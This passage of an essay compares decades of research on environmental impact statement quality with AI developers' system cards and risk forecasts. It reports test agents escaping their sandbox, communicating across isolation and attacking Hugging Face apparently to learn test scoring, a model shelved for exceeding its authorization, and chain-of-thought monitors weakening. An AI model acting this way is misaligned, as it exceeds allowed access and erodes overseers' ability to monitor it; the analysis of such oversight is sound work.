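EPA's early ratings of draft statements were low. Healy reports that in the first thirteen months EPA put 630 of 1,378 drafts (46%) in Category I, and 635 in Category II because they didn't contain enough information. It rated only eight unsatisfactory. After the ratings were split into two scales, EPA judged the adequacy of 564 drafts between December 1972 and May 1973. It found 34% adequate, 59% short of information and 7% inadequate. So two thirds of the American drafts had significant gaps three years after NEPA took effect. About the same proportion of British statements failed in their first year, though the two tests aren't equivalent.

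Tzoumis and Finegold (2000), in *Looking at the quality of draft environmental impact statements over time*, tracked ratings on both of EPA's scales. Drafts received lower ratings over time, and the top rating on each scale became harder to get. The three agencies that submitted the most drafts, the Forest Service, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Federal Highway Administration, performed inconsistently.

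Tzoumis (2007), in *Comparing the quality of draft environmental impact statements by agencies*, dates that decline from 1970 to 1997 and extends the study to 2004. (The 1970 date must be approximate, because EPA opened that December and first published grades eleven months later.) She added the Bureau of Land Management, which also writes many statements. Performance was still weak, with insufficient and sometimes inadequate information in the drafts. She found it especially disturbing that some agencies had occasional surges in the lowest grades.

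Both studies recommend that EPA track the ratings better and publish them together. The Corps was meant to learn from its grades. Each grade was public, but an agency or citizen who wanted to know whether the Corps was improving would have had to collect the grades from separate comments.

### Why the results conflict

EPA's ratings cover many more impact statements than the European studies do, so chance is a poor explanation for the decades-long decline in the American ratings. Chance could still explain some of the smaller results, particularly South Africa's. The more serious problem is that the American measure kept changing.

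The changes to the rating scale could have produced some of the decline without any change in the documents. On the last version of the scale, a draft rated LO didn't get a number for adequacy. Applying that rule to the ratings from December 1972 to May 1973 raises the inadequate share from 7% to 21%. EPA rated 364 drafts LO in that period, and excluding them leaves about 201 with an adequacy grade. All 42 drafts that EPA found inadequate remain, because EPA didn't rate their environmental effects at all and so gave none of them an LO. A researcher can avoid this problem by counting LO drafts as adequate, but then has to assume that they were.

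Under EPA's 1984 manual, review coordinators could also decide case by case whether to review a draft's adequacy. If they tended to review drafts that seemed weak, the grades would understate the average quality of all drafts.

The definitions became more demanding as well. In 1972 a draft got a 2 if it lacked the information EPA needed to assess the effects fully. Later, even a draft with all that information could get a 2, and so miss the top grade, if EPA's reviewer identified a reasonable alternative, within the range the agency had considered, that would do less harm.

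The graders probably became stricter too. In March 1971 EPA issued a press release criticizing the Interior Department's draft on the Alaska pipeline and recommending a delay. Interior officials were furious at being lectured by a new agency, and Healy thinks this made EPA more cautious for years. He also reports that EPA at first put speed ahead of thorough review, to show Congress that its comments wouldn't delay projects.

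Healy's example of the resulting leniency is a dam in Tioga County, Pennsylvania. EPA warned that algae would probably overgrow the reservoir and that the water it released might be low in oxygen. EPA wrote that these issues should be resolved before construction began, yet expressed only "reservations" about the final statement. The Corps had already awarded a $1.5 million construction contract when Healy wrote. He wanted environmentalists to consider suing EPA, so he was not a neutral judge of its toughness. But EPA did give its worst environmental grade to only 6 of 523 drafts between December 1972 and May 1973.

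In 1972–73 about 70% of the drafts that EPA rated for environmental effects got LO. By 2018 the vast majority got "environmental concerns", one step below LO, according to Fred Wagner, a lawyer quoted by the law firm Venable (2018). He thought the grades had "stopped being helpful a long time ago" because so many projects got the same one. This is one lawyer's impression, and it concerns the scale for projects, but it fits the decline that Tzoumis and Finegold found.

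Reviewers had good reasons to become stricter. Congress passed major laws on water pollution, endangered species and drinking water between 1972 and 1974, so a reviewer in 1997 had many more standards to check a project against than one in 1971. Scientists also knew more about what could go wrong. A draft that seemed adequate in 1972 might therefore deserve a 2 by 1997.

Harder projects could also have lowered the ratings. Ratings fell on both American scales, the one for the draft and the one for the project, which is weak evidence for this because a badly written draft doesn't make the project itself more harmful. If agencies increasingly used short environmental assessments for easy projects, the full statements would have covered harder projects on average. But stricter graders would also lower both scales, so the ratings can't separate the two explanations.

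EPA graded drafts that agencies were supposed to revise after comments, while the British researchers graded the finished documents that developers had submitted with their planning applications. This difference might explain why American grades were low. It would explain why they fell only if agencies had put less and less effort into drafts and relied on EPA to point out the gaps. That could have happened, but the studies of ratings don't test it.

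Timing may explain more of the differences between these results than the factors above. The European studies cover roughly the first eight years after assessments became compulsory, when people were still learning what a statement was. The United States had gone through the worst of that stage before EPA began grading. By November 1971 agencies already had the council's second set of guidelines and the Calvert Cliffs ruling. Rapid early improvement followed by a long period of little progress would fit both records, if changes in the scale and the graders account for at least part of the American decline.

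A fairly simple study could test this. Reviewers could grade American statements from, say, 1973, 1985 and 1997 by the same method, with the dates removed as far as possible. They would need to include both drafts and final versions, and to compare projects of similar size and type. Until somebody does this, the ratings are weak evidence that American statements got worse.

The grades are better evidence against the idea that agencies keep improving through practice alone. The agencies in Tzoumis's studies wrote more impact statements than anyone else in the country. After three decades they still couldn't reliably produce drafts with enough information, and at some agencies the number of very bad drafts rose sharply for a time. Stricter grading explains a gradual decline better than a sharp drop and recovery at one agency.

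### The parts that stayed weak

An overall grade may not show which parts of a document improved. In the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, the project descriptions and the presentation of results were better than the analysis of impacts, alternatives and mitigation. Planners and engineers are used to describing sites. Even so, the descriptions were weaker where the writers had to measure something, such as the amount of waste or the existing level of pollution.

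The persistent weaknesses were in four tasks:

- **Scoping.** Writers did not reliably pick out the effects that deserved the most attention.
- **Prediction.** They often failed to forecast how large an effect would be.
- **Significance.** They had trouble judging, and justifying, whether a predicted effect was serious.
- **Alternatives.** They frequently considered these too late, when the developer had already settled on a design.

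Mitigation also varied in quality, and writers often did not commit sufficiently to the measures they described. Lee and colleagues also mention concealed bias, which tends to remain after the layout and summary have improved.

These tasks are the main reason for doing an assessment. A statement can get a satisfactory overall grade with a D in one of them, so even the 71% satisfactory rate in the eight-country study doesn't mean 71% of the reports predicted impacts competently.

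*The Ecological Component of Environmental Impact Assessment* (Thompson, Treweek and Thurling, 1997) examined 179 British impact statements from 1988 to 1993, about 9% of all those produced. Potential effects on wildlife and habitats appeared in 93% of the sample, but only 9% of the statements tried to quantify them. A planning officer reading a typical statement could therefore learn that a road might harm a wood, but not how much of the wood or which species would be lost.

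The forecasts were weak partly because the fieldwork was limited. Only 81 of the 179 statements (45%) reported a new ecological survey. Of the 63 surveys with a recorded date, 37 took place between April and September, when surveyors can get representative results for most species. In statements that gave its length, the fieldwork usually lasted between one day and a week.

Surveyors also concentrated on what was easy to find. Forty per cent of the statements referred to surveys of higher plants (mainly flowering plants, conifers and ferns) and 20% to surveys of animals, some of which seem to have been casual sightings during a plant survey. Plants are easier to survey because they don't move and many more ecologists can identify them. Concentrating on them suited the developer's timetable but was not a good guide to which species the project threatened.

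In statements for projects that would affect rare or declining habitats, the usual claim was that the effects would not be significant or that the developer would minimise the damage. Thompson and colleagues reasonably ask what "significant" meant in these cases. Mitigation appeared in 78% of the statements, but only 23% described it in detail. A quarter of the 140 statements for projects other than roads, pipelines and power lines omitted the area of the site.

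Some of these figures are probably too harsh, because Thompson and colleagues assumed that a statement contained all the relevant work. An earlier study of 45 statements found original fieldwork in 84%, and also found that developers sometimes carried out surveys without reporting them. But a planning officer can't use a survey that isn't in the statement. The larger limitation is that Thompson and colleagues combined six years of documents, so their figures don't show whether the ecological work improved along with the overall grades.

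Experience with one kind of assessment didn't transfer easily to another. In the 1990s British local authorities began writing environmental appraisals of their land-use plans, which decide where building can happen across a whole district or county. Two Manchester students, Julia Bonde and Joanne Simpson, adapted the grading package and used it to grade nine of these appraisals from north-west England. Five got an F, three an E and one a D. When the reviewers also considered the plans and other planning documents, one appraisal reached a C.

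By then Britain had about ten years' experience of project statements, and authorities like these received them. The appraisals still had much the same weaknesses as the first project statements, especially in scoping, prediction, significance and alternatives. Lee and colleagues call the findings preliminary because the sample was small and came from one region. The government encouraged appraisals but did not require them, and nobody had yet settled what a good one should contain. This is largely true of model reports for frontier AI too, so their authors may not be able to use much of the skill developed in other kinds of assessment.

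None of the 179 statements in the wildlife study committed the developer to monitoring what happened after construction. The law didn't formally require monitoring, and without it, developers and planners had no routine way to find out which predictions were wrong. This made the statements' other defects harder to correct.

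## Whether predictions came true and decisions changed

A grader checks whether a forecast is clear and well supported, not whether it came true. In 1977 the US housing department prepared an impact statement for Newington Forest, a new subdivision in Virginia just north of a prison and police firing range. The department wrote that "there is no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983 a group of military police shot so badly that a few dozen bullets hit houses and yards there.

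A decision-maker can also ignore a forecast that is right, and no grade would reveal that either.

### Audits of forecasts

In *Forecasts and environmental decisionmaking*, Culhane, Friesema and Beecher (1987) compare what agencies forecast in 29 American statements, including the one for the firing range, with what happened. They drew 150 statements at random from those filed between 1974 and 1978, then picked 29, preferring projects that would give them about five years of results and that they could visit cheaply. The projects included dams, highways, nuclear plants and housing.

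According to textbooks of the time, an ideal forecast gave a number, in a suitable unit, for a named population or resource at a stated time, and explained how serious and how probable the effect was. Almost none of the 1,105 forecasts in the 29 statements came close to meeting this standard. Fewer than a quarter contained a number, nearly two thirds used only words, and only one gave a numerical probability.

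The researchers then tried to check 239 predicted effects using existing records and 120 interviews. They found adequate numerical data for only 53%, so many ratings rest on documents or on what local people remembered. They rated 69 forecasts (29%) as close or arguably accurate. Another 64 were right mainly because they were too vague to be wrong. Only 15 were clearly inconsistent with events. Most of the rest either got the direction right but the size wrong, or predicted a change that nobody could detect in the data.

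The interviews turned up only three effects that no one had anticipated, and only one was harmful. In five more cases, the agency had understated an effect so much that it could hardly claim to have predicted it. In one of those five, EPA had predicted the effect in its comments, but the Army Corps of Engineers had flatly denied it.

A forecast about school places in St. Paul, Minnesota, was "too vague to be wrong". The housing department wrote that the schools had "sufficient capacity" for children from a new apartment development. Enrolment at the local school had fallen from almost 600 to about 300, so enrolment could have doubled without contradicting the forecast. Culhane and colleagues defend the forecast as common sense. They argue that Congress wanted agencies to think about consequences and expose their plans to scrutiny, not to supply researchers with data to test.

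That argument is fair for a half-empty school but much less convincing when the forecast is the reason for the project. The Corps justified deepening a harbour channel near Boston by predicting that deeper-draught tankers would use it. It finished the channel as promised in 1977, but the number of deep-draught ships then fell from 30–50 a year to 15–25 because the power station that had been their main customer closed.

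Forecasts about controversial effects scored lowest in this audit, averaging 2.29 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.80 for all forecasts. Promises of mitigation scored highest, at 3.28, which isn't surprising because an agency controls whether it keeps its promises.

In a later British audit, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 projects and could test 488 of them. They judged 383 of those, or 79%, accurate or nearly accurate, and found only six effects that nobody had predicted. Of all 865 predictions, 44% were accurate or nearly accurate, 12% were wrong, and 44% could not be tested, mainly because of missing data, vague wording and questions of timing. If the writers of the assessments were vaguest where they were least sure, the 79% figure overstates how accurate their predictions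 were.

Buckley's *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (1991) covered only quantified, scientifically testable forecasts. Their average accuracy was 44%. This figure measures how close the forecasts came to the outcomes, so it isn't comparable with the British 79%, which is the share of forecasts that came true. If the 44% is the smaller of forecast and outcome divided by the larger, the typical effect differed from its forecast by a factor of more than two.

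Forecasts averaged 33% accuracy where an effect turned out worse than predicted, and 53% where it was as predicted or milder. Part of that gap exists because the second group includes every forecast that was exactly right. Even so, assessors who underestimated a harm tended to underestimate it by a lot.

The British result doesn't show that forecasting improved after the 1970s, because the audits used different measures. It may not have improved, because the lack of monitoring "has greatly hampered the development of predictive methods", according to Joanne Treweek, one of the researchers who examined wildlife in 179 British statements, quoted in Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*.

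People who write impact assessments still tend not to express uncertainty, perhaps because they want to look confident and avoid being challenged, according to *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, published by EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand.

### What the law makes of a bad forecast

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that NEPA lets an agency go ahead with a project even when it has correctly forecast the harm. The case concerned a permit for a ski resort on national forest land in Washington State. Opponents argued that the Forest Service needed a complete plan to mitigate the resort's effects and a worst-case analysis for the local mule deer. An appeals court had agreed with them.

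The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. NEPA required the Forest Service to discuss mitigation, but not to adopt a mitigation plan. The agency could even have approved the resort while expecting to lose the entire deer herd, if it had followed the procedure and decided that the benefits of skiing justified the loss. The Court wrote that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise" action. It also accepted that agencies no longer had to analyse the worst case, because the Council on Environmental Quality had dropped that rule in 1986. Agencies now had to consider unlikely catastrophes only where credible science supported the possibility.

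NEPA forbids an agency to decide first and assess afterwards, but courts have trouble enforcing this. A judge can order a new assessment but has no good way to tell whether the agency has reconsidered its decision. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court found that federal officials had signed an agreement to support whaling by the Makah tribe before they assessed the effects of the whaling. The court ordered a new assessment, done with an open mind. The officials wrote one and again found no significant impact.

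In 2025 the Supreme Court also made weak impact statements harder to challenge. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had rejected the agency's statement, which was more than 3,600 pages long, because it included too little about extra drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, with three justices giving narrower reasons.

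Under the main opinion, judges should defer substantially to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of its impact statement. The agency needn't assess the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. A defect in the statement justifies overturning an approval only if there is reason to think a better statement might have changed the decision.

One benefit is that agencies now have less reason to pad their statements, which they had done since the 1970s because they feared lawsuits. But the risk of losing in court also made the Atomic Energy Commission rebuild its reviews after Calvert Cliffs. A legislature that copied NEPA for AI today and relied on the courts to enforce it would be copying a weaker law than the one that produced most of the environmental record.

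### Whether assessments changed projects

A law that only requires agencies to assess a project's effects could still change what they build. Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004), in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, compare a dozen studies, mostly from Europe, of whether assessment changes decisions. They conclude that it usually has a moderate influence on approvals, and that it often leads to minor adjustments rather than a different site or kind of project.

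Wood and Jones (1997), one of the most useful of these studies, examined 40 British planning decisions. Developers modified about two thirds of the projects. They changed 31% of all projects only before publishing the statement, 16% only afterwards, and 21% at both stages. Counting only changes made after publication would therefore have missed almost half of the modified projects.

Wood and Jones also asked planning officers how the assessments had affected the decision. About a third said the assessments had a substantial or considerable influence on their recommendations. But an officer thought the decision would have gone the other way without an assessment in only one case, and 47% thought the assessment had made no difference to the decision. The rest mentioned other benefits, such as information they could use to set conditions on the project. If American officials are at all similar,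 opponents will rarely be able to pass the test in *Seven County*.

These answers come from people's accounts of their own decisions, which may be too generous. Wood and Jones noticed that the influence that officers described often didn't appear in their written reports. A Dutch government study of ten assessments found the same pattern. Project documents showed an effect in two cases, reconstructing events raised the number to four, and the people involved believed there had been an effect in six. Ten cases are very few, and documents can leave out real influence, but I would still trust a survey in this field less than a comparison of successive designs.

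<br>

A larger Dutch study of 100 projects found a clear effect in 79% of them. But when asked whether the benefits justified the time and money, 40% of respondents reported a large or reasonable net benefit, 30% a small one and 30% none.

A developer who knows that an assessment would expose a terrible project may never propose it, and this kind of influence leaves no record. Cashmore and colleagues find evidence that assessment deters such proposals, but say the effect would be extremely difficult to measure accurately.

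There are fewer American studies, and their findings conflict. *Toward NEPA performance* (Emerson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2022) describes one analysis of several hundred environmental impact statements on proposed wilderness areas, which found little effect on agencies' decisions. Another, of 16 oil and gas statements, found that the expected environmental damage fell substantially between draft and final versions. Emerson and colleagues suggest that it may matter who decides, since Congress makes the final decision on wilderness areas, while the agency that assesses an oil and gas project also approves it.

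If they are right, AI developers are well placed to act on their own assessments, because the same company writes the report and controls the release. But developers also have a stronger commercial reason to go ahead. A developer that publishes its report on release day misses the changes made after outsiders read a statement, which affected 37% of projects in the British sample. Its report can influence the model only before then, while engineers can still alter it.

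### Forecasts in model reports

Some model reports contain forecasts that readers can check, at least roughly, against later events. In its *Deep Research System Card* of February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross that threshold soon. That July it released ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, also from February 2025, gave a "substantial probability" that the company's next model would need its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards and Claude Sonnet 4 without them.

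Both forecasts look accurate, but neither was independently tested. Each company decided for itself whether its new model had reached the threshold, and each described its decision as a precaution taken without definite proof. "Near future" and "substantial probability" are also vague enough to fit many outcomes. And the forecasts cover only what a model can do, not how many people will misuse it or how much damage they will cause.

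OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) includes a more ambitious forecast. The company asked expert forecasters how its release choices might speed up a race among AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would reduce that danger. This is close to the comparison of alternatives that NEPA requires. But OpenAI didn't wait the six months, so nobody can check whether waiting would have helped.

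Other statements can't be proved wrong, whatever happens. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 1 September the company announced that Astra had reached it. The warning was useful, and OpenAI tightened its controls. But, much like the forecast about the school in St. Paul, the warning would have been just as correct if Astra had fallen far short.

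### Harm before release, and a release that didn't happen

A duty to assess a model before release does nothing about harm that occurs before release. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

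METR investigated separately and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

The test itself caused the harm, so a report due at release would have come too late, however good it was. California's rule on internal use comes closer to covering this case, but it applies only to catastrophic risk, and a break-in at one company may fall well below that level.

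Environmental assessors have long treated construction itself as a source of harm. For the harbour near Boston, the Corps had to blast rock close to petroleum tanks. It promised to keep vibration at the nearest building on shore to 0.5 inches per second, and hired a consultant to measure every blast. Over 36 days of blasting, one reading exceeded the limit, at 0.53. The auditors rounded it down and counted the promise as kept. An AI developer could make similar commitments before a dangerous test begins by stating which outside systems the agents could reach, who is monitoring the test, and what would make staff stop it.

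In the second case, by contrast, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably keep to what it was authorized to do. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The assessment seems to have stopped the release altogether, an outcome the British planning officers almost never saw.

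OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is weak evidence for a legal duty, because the state laws didn't require it. The company was also under heavy pressure after the Hugging Face attack and had just paused training of its most capable models after another incident, so the tests alone may not have led to the decision.

The case also shows why it will be hard to measure how much assessments influence decisions. California doesn't require a transparency report for a model that is never released, so the public record will mostly contain assessments that ended in a release and will leave out the most influential ones, those that prevented a release.

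### Rewriting a forecast so that someone can score it

Here is an invented sentence of a kind that would fit easily into a model report: "With our safeguards in place, users are unlikely to obtain working attack code from the model." If a few users succeed, the developer can reply that it only said "unlikely". A version that someone could score might read:

> There is a 20% chance that, within 90 days of release, outside testers will find a single method that makes the model produce working attack code for at least 25 of 50 requests it should refuse. An independent laboratory will choose the requests in advance and judge the results. Ten testers will have 40 hours each. We will publish the outcome by day 120. If the testers succeed, we will restrict the model's coding tools until we fix the fault.

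The new version has most of the elements recommended in the 1970s textbooks, including a number, a unit, a date and a probability. Its last sentence shows how seriously the developer takes the result and ties the forecast to a decision. The fixed hours matter because a developer could otherwise succeed by ensuring that nobody looked very hard. The laboratory can publish the score without the method.

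A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. A developer that gives the testers a 20% chance of success scores 0.2² = 0.04 if they fail and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if they succeed. A developer that always says 50% scores 0.25, and a forecast scores better than that only if it puts more than 50% on the outcome that occurs.

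One result proves very little, because events with a 20% chance do sometimes happen. Out of twenty events given that chance, about four should happen. If nine or more did, the developer would have been either very unlucky or too optimistic. If the forecasts were independent, that would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. They wouldn't be fully independent, because one flaw in a company's methods could spoil several at once. Still, a company that releases models every few months could build up such a record within a few years.

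Scoring helps much less with catastrophes. If a developer puts the chance that its model will cause mass deaths within a year at 1 in 1,000, and a critic puts it at 1 in 10, a year without a disaster does little to show who was right, because the developer gave that outcome a 99.9% probability and the critic gave it 90%. A regulator would have to judge the developer's estimate indirectly, from how well the developer has predicted more common events, such as safeguards failing or agents getting out of a test.

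## The quality of the reports AI developers publish now

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a flagship model with a system card in the first three days of September 2026. The cards are long, detailed and in places unflattering to the companies. They contain far more measurement than the British environmental statements of the early 1990s, but nearly all of it concerns how the models behaved in tests. The companies state their overall conclusions about risk as words or levels, not as probabilities.

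### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share one set of weights, is more than 200 pages long. Fable 5.1 is the public version, with filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is for vetted customers. The card covers weapons, hacking, the automation of AI research, everyday harms such as bad answers to suicidal users, and the model's honesty and apparent welfare.

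Anthropic has two thresholds for a model's ability to help make chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic assumed that its model had reached the lower threshold and concluded that the model had not reached the higher one.

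Automated tests alone didn't settle that second question. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a virology test where human experts averaged 22%, and it matched the best people who had tried an RNA sequence design task. Anthropic gave heavy weight to specialists who worked through attack scenarios with the model. The biologists' median rating of its usefulness was 2 out of 4. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. Nobody gave it a 4, the mark for a world-leading expert, and reviewers found overly optimistic plans and guesses presented as firm figures. The conclusion is reasonable, but the chemists disagreed so much that a different panel might have reached another one.

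The evidence on the model's ability to do AI research is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic thinks the model can't replace its researchers, mainly because they used it every day and it didn't come close. The company also measures the pace of its research but redacts many of the figures. METR had ten business days of access and thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but said it had not tried to verify whether Anthropic was complying with its own thresholds.

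OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, "High" for biology and chemistry, and below "High" for the ability to improve AI systems. For biology, OpenAI lists four tests of laboratory knowledge, each with a threshold based on how human experts performed. Astra exceeded three of the thresholds.

In one of those three, the scoring rule decided the result. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions and a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 63% correctly but refused many of the others. OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that won't answer may still know the answer. This raised the score to 90%, a difference equivalent to 16 questions. In a safety assessment, it is better to overestimate what a model knows than to underestimate it, and OpenAI reports both scores.

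OpenAI also describes its safeguards in detail. It encrypts saved copies of the model and monitors all of Astra's work with software tools, using a system that can alert staff to stop a task. But the monitors partly depend on reading the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem, and OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. The company writes that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that the model is well behaved. It doesn't say there what the limit is, so readers couldn't tell if a later model crossed it.

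Anthropic and OpenAI used some of the same tests, but readers can't easily compare the results. Both used virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Anthropic treats any score above the experts' average of 22% as notable, while OpenAI sets its threshold at 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of experts. Both models easily exceeded their developer's threshold. Both companies also used a test from Dyno Therapeutics, which asks a model to predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus will assemble properly. OpenAI supplied 5,000 labelled examples and scored how well Astra ranked the remaining sequences. Anthropic supplied no labelled examples from the test's own family of sequences and scored yes-or-no predictions. Mythos 5.1 exceeded Anthropic's threshold and Astra fell short of OpenAI's, but these results don't show which model is better at the task.

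### Publication dates and corrections

Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI published an update on its preparations but left the details of its testing for the system card "at launch", so outsiders had no draft to comment on.

OpenAI then revised the card three times in September. On the 9th it expanded its account of the limits of its behavioural tests, explaining that a test with no failures doesn't show that the model is reliable elsewhere. It also removed a chart it thought might confuse readers. On the 22nd it corrected health scores that had come from a misconfigured test. An agency following the older NEPA sequence would have made changes like these between the draft and the final statement. OpenAI published and dated the changes, which is to its credit, but people who read the card on release day saw the weaker version.

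Anthropic also revises its reports after publishing them. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists corrected scores and a link to a separate report on the risk of sabotage, which the company published on 10 February, at least four days after the card. Anthropic also reworded a commitment to cover "all future frontier models" more capable than an earlier one, instead of "all future models". It said the new wording matched the original promise. The extra word still matters, because the company can argue about which models are at the frontier.

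Other developers have been slower. Google gave users an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Researchers complained about how little safety testing it described. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. California could now fine a developer for a similar delay if the early version counted as a release.

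### What graders have found

The nearest equivalent to the Manchester studies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and use.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
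| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 |

These averages rose and then fell, but they don't measure the same thing each year. In 2023 the researchers gathered public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit information, and some disclosed details they had never published. In 2025 they added indicators on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The 18-point drop could come from tougher indicators and the addition of more secretive companies, much as changes in EPA's scale and graders could explain its falling ratings.

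In the 2025 edition of the index, companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people used their models and with what effects. Anyone checking an impact forecast would need the information on use and effects. The index measures openness, not safety. IBM scored 95, but few people worry that its models will cause a catastrophe.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the companies' policies instead of their reports. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. They calculated that a company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practices already present among the twelve, which means much of the possible improvement requires no new research. They graded the frameworks only once, so their scores don't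 show a trend.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group very worried about advanced AI, has a panel give AI companies letter grades. Between December 2024 and late 2025, OpenAI rose from a D+ to a C+ and Anthropic from a C to a C+. These grades cover much more than model reports, and the institute changed the indicators it uses between editions.

None of these schemes closely assesses how developers report dangerous-capability tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote the STREAM standard for this purpose, beginning with chemical and biological tests. Under it, developers should give enough detail about the questions, the grading, the model version and the comparison with human performance for an outsider to judge the result. They should also explain what result would have changed their conclusion. Scoring every major system card since 2023 against STREAM would produce a better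 series than any existing one.

All these scores date from before California's law took effect. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" and thought that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science. Bommasani helps to lead the transparency index, so these findings are not independent of the index's scores. Still, AI reports have not yet shown anything like the early improvement in European environmental reports.

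### One card under the Manchester criteria

The Manchester package can be roughly adapted to an AI model report. The grades below for Anthropic's September card are only an illustration, because a proper review would need criteria written for AI and two people grading separately.

| Area | Strengths | Weaknesses | Illustrative grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and baseline | Explains both versions of the model; compares results with earlier models and human experts | Describes training data only in general terms | B |
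| Key impacts | Tests many dangerous abilities; reports experts' disagreements | States the risk of catastrophe in words, with no probability | D |
| Alternatives and mitigation | Describes filters, restricted access and monitoring | Risk conclusions don't compare this release with a delay or a narrower one | C |
| Communication | Clear summary that includes bad results; identifies the version tested | Very long; refers readers to a separate, partly redacted risk report | B |

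A strict reviewer might fail the whole card because of the D, while a more lenient one could point out that nobody knows how to calculate the chance of a biological attack. The Manchester test is whether an official could make an informed decision from the card alone. The card probably passes for everyday harms, but for AI research the official would also need the figures that Anthropic redacts.

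AI model reports therefore partly resemble environmental impact assessments, which are good at description and weak at prediction. AI developers publish hundreds of numbers, but these measure how the model performs in tests, not what will happen once people use it. Companies also disclose less about how they made the model than a road builder would about a road.

Anthropic's ratings of the risk that a model causes a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions show the problem with predictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, rated this risk "very low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, gave the same rating for Fable 5. By 1 September, the company rated the risk from its models as "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, though it said its arguments probably still supported a lower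 rating.

It is good that Anthropic raised its rating in public, but no one can tell whether the earlier rating was wrong or how large the change was. Moving from "very low" to "low" could mean that the company's estimate rose tenfold, from one chance in 10,000 to one in 1,000, or that it barely rose, from one in 1,000 to one in 900.

The most promising forecast in either card comes from OpenAI, which tried to predict how Astra would behave when OpenAI employees used it for programming. It replayed 54,218 past tasks up to the last step and had both Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue from there. An automated monitor flagged actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object, such as disabling a monitoring system. It raised 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra, a drop of 53%.

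OpenAI also monitors its employees' real use of the model, so it can check whether the rate fell by about half, as forecast. Few of the 1,105 forecasts in the American audit were that specific. The forecast covers only one company's programmers, and OpenAI warns that it isn't a direct measure of safety among the public. The forecast will be most useful if OpenAI publishes the comparison in its next card, including anything the simulation got wrong.

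### Whether the new laws changed the reports

The clearest sign of the new laws in the September cards is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how the company meets its obligations under regulations including California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The system card applies this framework's risk levels alongside those of Anthropic's older voluntary policy. Promises that used to be voluntary may therefore now be enforceable in California.

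This doesn't show that the law improved the reports. Both companies were publishing system cards years before it took effect, and the September cards contain far more than the summaries it requires. The public can't grade the fuller reports that go to the EU's AI Office. The two companies with the longest cards had the least to fix, so a better test of the laws would be whether companies that used to publish late or thin reports now publish them sooner and in more detail.

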